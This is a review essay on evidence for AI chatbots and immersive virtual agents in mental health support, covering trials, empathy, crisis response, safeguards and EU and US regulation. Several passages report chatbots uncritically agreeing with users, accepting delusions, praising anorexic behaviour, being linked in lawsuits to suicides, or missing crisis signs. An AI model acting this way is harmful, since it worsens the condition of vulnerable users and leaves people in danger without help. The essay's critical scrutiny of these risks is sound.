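The framework's central claim is that the depth of the experience can affect how much the support helps. Frisone and colleagues know of no adequately controlled trial in which immersive agents produced better mental health outcomes than text. They cite brain-imaging studies in which emotionally responsive virtual characters activated areas involved in empathy and in understanding other people. This suggests that people respond socially to such characters but, as they acknowledge, does not establish a clinical benefit.

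The most direct test of a moving figure against a still one found no significant difference in symptoms. *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Byrne, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 209 students used an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy for two weeks. The app's virtual coach was either animated or still, and either held a spoken dialogue or did not. Average depression scores fell slightly, from 6.35 to 5.5 on a 24-point scale, but neither animation nor dialogue had a significant effect. Many of the students had few symptoms to begin with, which left little room for one version to do better. Students with the animated coach rated the app as easier to use, more satisfying and more useful, but these ratings are not evidence that animation helped them recover.

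*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) compared a robot with a chatbot for therapy exercises at home and concluded in favour of the robot. The result does not carry over directly to a figure on a screen, because a robot is in the room with the user and a physical body may have a different effect from a picture of one.

*CyberSelf* comes closer to the immersive level. Its virtual character is a double that copies the user's face and voice. The double describes the user's problem, and the user advises it as she would a friend. This resembles the last phase of the body-image procedure from Riva's group, in which a patient comforts her own virtual figure.

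In the main experiment, 24 people discussed a current problem with three versions of the agent: text only, text with the copied voice, and the full double. Mood, hope, resilience and anxiety improved with all three, and the full double produced the largest gains on most measures. However, participants had deliberately brought up their negative feelings before the first questionnaire, so some improvement was likely whatever followed. They also talked longest with the full double, which may account for part of its advantage. Everyone wore a headset, even for the text version, so the experiment did not compare virtual reality with typing on a phone. A four-week study with 12 other people found continued gains, but it tested only the full double.

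The best evidence for immersion comes from a treatment without an AI agent. *Cognitive Behavioral Immersion for Depression* (Ezawa, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 306 adults with depressive symptoms to a headset, an ordinary screen or a waiting group. Both treatment groups could attend eight weekly sessions in a virtual world, where human coaches taught the same cognitive behavioural skills. Depression and anxiety fell faster with the headset than with the screen (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02), and the improvements largely lasted through six months of follow-up.

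That result is encouraging for Riva's emphasis on presence, but the study has several weaknesses. Participants knew which treatment they had and reported their own symptoms, and those in the virtual-reality group received a new headset by post. The main analysis included 98 of the 102 people in that group but only 86 of the 102 in the screen group, because the others had completed too few questionnaires. One author was affiliated with XRHealth, the company behind the programme.

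The headset group's improvement in depression was associated with feeling physically present in the virtual world. But Ezawa measured presence only at the end of treatment, so people who were already feeling better may have found the world more absorbing. Participants also met real people there, so the trial supports using headsets to bring patients and human coaches together. It did not test replacing the coaches with a language model.

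## Empathy, the therapeutic relationship and safety

Riva and his co-authors have had doubts about whether a program can give psychological support since their earliest article on the subject, and those doubts have become more specific. In 2024, Dakanalis and colleagues raised concerns about biased data and the risk that patients would become detached. In 2025, Riva and colleagues wrote that AI "is not a person" and so has no empathy, humour or irony. In 2026, Frisone and colleagues explained why this might matter to a client, arguing that support depends on two people responding to each other's bodies and on challenges that make the client reflect on herself.

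### How language models differ from minds

These doubts rest on a comparison of how people and language models acquire meaning. In *Psychomatics*, Riva, Mantovani and colleagues (2024) start from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that a word gets its value from its relations with other words. "Tree" means what it does partly because "bush" and "plant" mean something else. A language model learns many of these relations from text. People also draw meaning from what they see, feel and imagine. Someone once bitten by a dog connects the word "dog" with fear as well as with its definition. A model has never felt that fear, though it can describe it because many people have written about it.

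Irony is also difficult for models. Paul Grice, who studied how conversation works, observed that speakers normally try to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative. A client who says "Another lovely weekend with my mother" may not mean it and expects her therapist to notice. Riva and colleagues argue that models follow Grice's rules closely but can miss it when someone breaks them on purpose, especially when the clue is in the face or tone of voice.

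Some of this is out of date. *Psychomatics* says that models, unlike people, can't check claims against outside information, but retrieval, which the PMVE design relies on, gives a model documents to check them against. The article also says that models struggle with sarcasm unless they are specifically trained on it. But more training text would not give a model a body, and Riva, Sajno and colleagues write in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* that the lack of embodied understanding "isn't merely a temporary limitation".

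Humane Technology Lab's *What hypnosis can teach us about Artificial Intelligence* describes a later article in which Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani liken language models to the mind under hypnosis. They argue that in both, behaviour comes from automatic pattern completion without strong executive control. Even if they are right about how behaviour arises, the difference in experience remains, because a hypnotized person still has a body and feelings.

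### The argument from the body and from challenge

Frisone and colleagues begin by arguing that a client and therapist adjust to each other's expressions, posture and rhythm before they think about what is happening between them. A text chatbot cannot take part in this physical exchange.

Frisone and colleagues then discuss self-reflection, which means examining one's own thoughts, feelings and beliefs. A clinician encourages it by judging when to comfort a client and when to question him. If a man says that all his colleagues despise him, a therapist might ask what happened that day, and later ask whether the colleague who drove him home despises him too. Frisone and colleagues write that language models lack the awareness and intentions needed to do this. They conclude that chatbots can imitate parts of the dialogue but are "not yet capable of eliciting insight-oriented transformation".

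The claim about the body is too strong as a general rule. Frisone and colleagues support it with an article on psychotherapy for schizophrenia, but its argument may not apply to someone with mild anxiety. Therapists also help people by telephone, when neither can see the other. In the group's own studies of COVID Feel Good, distress fell without a therapist.

The argument also fits poorly with the design it introduces. Frisone and colleagues write that developers can overcome the current limitations, and they propose a voice, a face and a virtual body. These give the user something to respond to, but the program still has no feelings. If attunement requires two living bodies, an animated one will not provide it. The design could work only if the appearance of attunement is enough, and in that case the lack of a living body was never the obstacle. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* had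 advised designers to be open about a system's limits and not to create "the illusion of human-like understanding". A warm voice and a sympathetic face are likely to strengthen that illusion.

### Feeling understood and getting better

Someone can accept that the program feels nothing and still reject the claims that users therefore do not feel understood and that treatment therefore fails.

Riva's group assumes that the program feels nothing. Yirmiya and Fonagy, in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, take the same view but distinguish three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is recognizing what another person feels, affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is making an effort for that person's sake. They think AI can imitate the cognitive kind well but lacks the other two.

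Many users do feel understood. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite studies in which people felt more "heard" by AI-generated replies than by replies from people without professional training. However, participants rated the same reply as less attuned when they believed it came from AI. AGI's *Intelligenza artificiale, la psicologia e i pazienti* (June 2026) reported an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists. Among those whose patients had continuing conversations with chatbots, 68% had heard or noticed that patients felt supported or understood. This figure is a share of psychologists, not patients, but it contradicts any general claim that people cannot feel understood by software.

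The best evidence against the claim that treatment fails is Heinz and colleagues' 2025 randomized trial of Therabot, a text chatbot. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the developers spent over 100,000 hours on the program and fine-tuned its language model on expert-curated mental health dialogues. The trial enrolled 210 adults with clinically significant depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 received daily prompts to talk with Therabot, while the other 104 were on a waiting list.

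Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points at eight weeks. A fall of at least five points counts as clinically meaningful. The Therabot group exceeded that on average, but the waiting group improved too, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. At four weeks, Therabot's advantage was 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns. Effects of that size are usually considered large, but the estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for anxiety from 0.38 to 1.30. Participants reported a working alliance comparable to that of outpatients in psychotherapy.

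These results count heavily against the view that treatment needs a partner with a body and feelings. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, so it does not show that the two are equally good. The participants were volunteers who knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already receiving other treatment. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, proposes comparing such programs with a chatbot that holds a conversation but leaves out the therapeutic techniques. That would show how much of the benefit comes from those techniques and how much from expectation or company. Kabrel also wants direct comparisons with human therapists and at least 6 to 12 months of follow-up, since many people relapse after improving.

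### Warmth, challenge and repair

Defenders of the group's argument can reply that a high alliance score may reflect little more than warmth. In human therapy, the alliance sometimes comes under strain. For example, a therapist might point out that a client arrives late whenever they plan to discuss her father. The client takes offence and nearly leaves treatment, but they talk it through, and she learns that a relationship can survive her anger. *From Alliance to Nexus* (2026), a viewpoint article on digital therapy, cites research in which repairing such ruptures strengthened the alliance and helped treatment. Clients don't get this benefit from a chatbot that always agrees with them, because there is no rupture to repair.

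The article sorts chatbots into three levels. An informational system answers questions, a supportive one also comforts, and a transformational one can challenge the user and repair the relationship afterwards. If someone cannot sleep after a divorce, a supportive system offers sympathy and general advice, while a transformational one would ask about their earlier relationships and present support, and watch for signs that it had misunderstood. The article places current systems in the lower two levels. It cites a comparison in which raters found chatbots more empathetic than therapists, but the therapists explored more and asked more clarifying questions.

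*From Alliance to Nexus* also argues that researchers should measure an alliance only with systems at the highest level. This partly decides by definition whether an alliance exists, because Therabot's users could not have had one whatever they reported. Researchers would learn more by recording how often a chatbot challenges people and whether those who become annoyed with it return. How much challenge people need depends on the problem. Someone learning to manage panic may benefit from clear instructions and encouragement, whereas Kabrel expects the relationship to matter most in treating personality disorders and trauma from past relationships.

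Developers can train chatbots to explore more and ask better questions. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemini model on simulated first interviews with psychiatric patients. In the test, 32 psychiatrists played patients and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which version had conducted each interview. The trained version's interviews had a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original. It scored significantly higher on 17 of 18 clinical skills, all except fostering the relationship. An alliance questionnaire showed no difference, but only 21 of the 60 pairs of interviews produced usable answers, so the effect of such training on the alliance remains unknown.

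### Responding to a crisis

Frisone and colleagues propose detecting suicide risk by combining a list of warning words with software that estimates what the user intends, rather than relying on a model's general abilities. Estimating intent is necessary because a word list alone would flag "this commute is killing me" and miss "I've found a new home for the dog, so everything is sorted". When the system detects danger, the agent should acknowledge the risk, avoid procedural advice, offer crisis services in the user's region and urgently involve a human. It should continue the conversation only to support and steady the user.

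To show the need for such rules, the group cites a finding that only about 44% of chatbot responses to suicidal messages were appropriate. The figure comes from a 2023 scoping review by Xue and colleagues, so the chatbots it covers are now at least three years old. Frisone and colleagues nevertheless use it to say that many chatbots "still" fail. They also cite a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, in which language models did well on questions of very low or very high suicide risk but were inconsistent on those in between.

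Schmidgall and colleagues provide more recent evidence, although their program conducts interviews and does not give therapy. They wrote 256 simulated cases to provoke unsafe behaviour, including patients who hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. The original model failed to direct patients in acute danger to urgent care in 30.5% of cases, compared with 12.9% (33 cases) after training. It missed warning signs in 10.9% of cases before training and 6.2% after. The researchers made the cases unusually hard, so these are not failure rates for real patients. The model was also small, and its results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The 44% figure came from different tests and is not comparable with these rates.

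Many of the remaining failures were omissions. A filter can block a dangerous sentence, but it cannot add a question missing from the model's reply. A list of warning words can also miss danger that a user conceals, so a support agent needs to ask about risk as well.

A chatbot service needs staff if it is to hand users over to a human. In the Therabot trial, trained staff reviewed every reply after the program had sent it. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, a total of 28 interventions for 106 people. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions over a similar period, and some harmful replies would still reach users before staff reviewed them.

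### People who need special safeguards

Frisone and colleagues say that support agents are unsuitable for some conditions. They want special safeguards for people with psychotic symptoms, severe mania or eating disorders, because a general-purpose chatbot may reinforce harmful beliefs. It might accept a delusion as fact, or praise someone with anorexia for her discipline. *From Alliance to Nexus* mentions press reports and lawsuits that link chatbots to worsening delusions, suicides and a homicide. These are allegations and do not show how common such harm is, but they involve the kind of uncritical agreement that worries Riva's group.

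The list includes eating disorders, which are among Riva's main clinical subjects. Therabot reduced weight concerns in people at high risk of these disorders, so the diagnosis need not rule out every chatbot. But Therabot had specialized training and staff checked its replies, which is close to what the group means by special safeguards.

Immersion adds the risk of dissociation, in which a person feels detached from herself or her surroundings. Frisone and colleagues recommend screening before a session, time limits, gradual exposure and a debriefing afterwards. Screening should identify people likely to react badly, and debriefing lets the clinician check that the patient is calm and oriented before she goes home. The article doesn't specify a screening test or a time limit in minutes, so a clinic would have to choose its own.

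The group's example of an immersive agent is for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the group warns in the same article that immersion may trigger dissociation or overwhelming emotion in people with trauma-related dissociative disorders. Clinicians would have to tell these patients apart, which is difficult because some people with post-traumatic stress disorder also dissociate, and may do so for the first time during a session. A patient who dissociates might fall silent, which an agent could treat as a pause in the conversation, and the headset hides part of her face from the therapist. Until a trial has monitored such reactions, post-traumatic stress disorder is a poor choice for an early test of immersive agents.

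Yirmiya and Fonagy worry that people with complex trauma may trust a program too readily once it seems to understand them, and may take what it writes as fact.

### Over-reliance, privacy and oversight

In the American survey, 36% of psychologists said patients were developing some dependence on a chatbot, and 15% reported delusions or distorted thinking in patients. The survey cannot show that chatbots caused these problems, since people who are already unwell may use them more. Dependence is an awkward risk for the PMVE framework because it aims to deepen the user's bond with the agent. Frisone and colleagues warn that a very human voice can encourage unrealistic expectations and overdependence, and want agents to be open about their limits.

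Humane Technology Lab's *Psychotechnologies for well-being* reports that Riva spoke about technology and loneliness on the Italian television programme *ConverseRai*. The discussion covered how young people can have more relationships than earlier generations and still be lonelier. Riva suggested looking at technology differently instead of concentrating on its drawbacks. The report does not mention chatbots as therapists.

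The law also requires openness. Frisone and colleagues cite Article 50 of the EU AI Act in saying that an agent should identify itself as AI, show when emotion recognition is active and label synthetic content. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 would apply from 2 August 2026. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as the voice, so the duty to disclose it may not apply to an agent that estimates emotion from words alone.

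Disclosing that an agent is an AI may make it seem less empathetic, because people rate replies lower when they attribute them to AI. But Therabot's users knew they were talking with a program and still reported a good therapeutic alliance.

Safety checks can conflict with privacy, because someone who reviews conversations for signs of danger also reads about a user's marriage or drinking. European data protection law requires extra protection for health information. Frisone and colleagues want providers to keep as little data as possible, replace names with codes and establish a lawful basis before reusing conversations. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers only certain organizations and their partners. For chatbots it doesn't cover, the group would apply the Federal Trade Commission's rule on notifying people when their health data leaks.

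The group also wants clinicians to be able to see what went into an agent's decision, read a plain-language explanation, and override or stop the agent. It cites a US Food and Drug Administration criterion for software that advises professionals, which says clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. But an agent that talks directly with a patient has often answered before a clinician can review anything.

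Updates make oversight harder, since a new version of the model may respond differently to the same message. The new EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Frisone and colleagues therefore want developers to document every version, log changes that affect safety and be able to restore an earlier version. Clinics need those records too, because a trial tests only one version of an agent, and an update could change how it answers a suicidal user.
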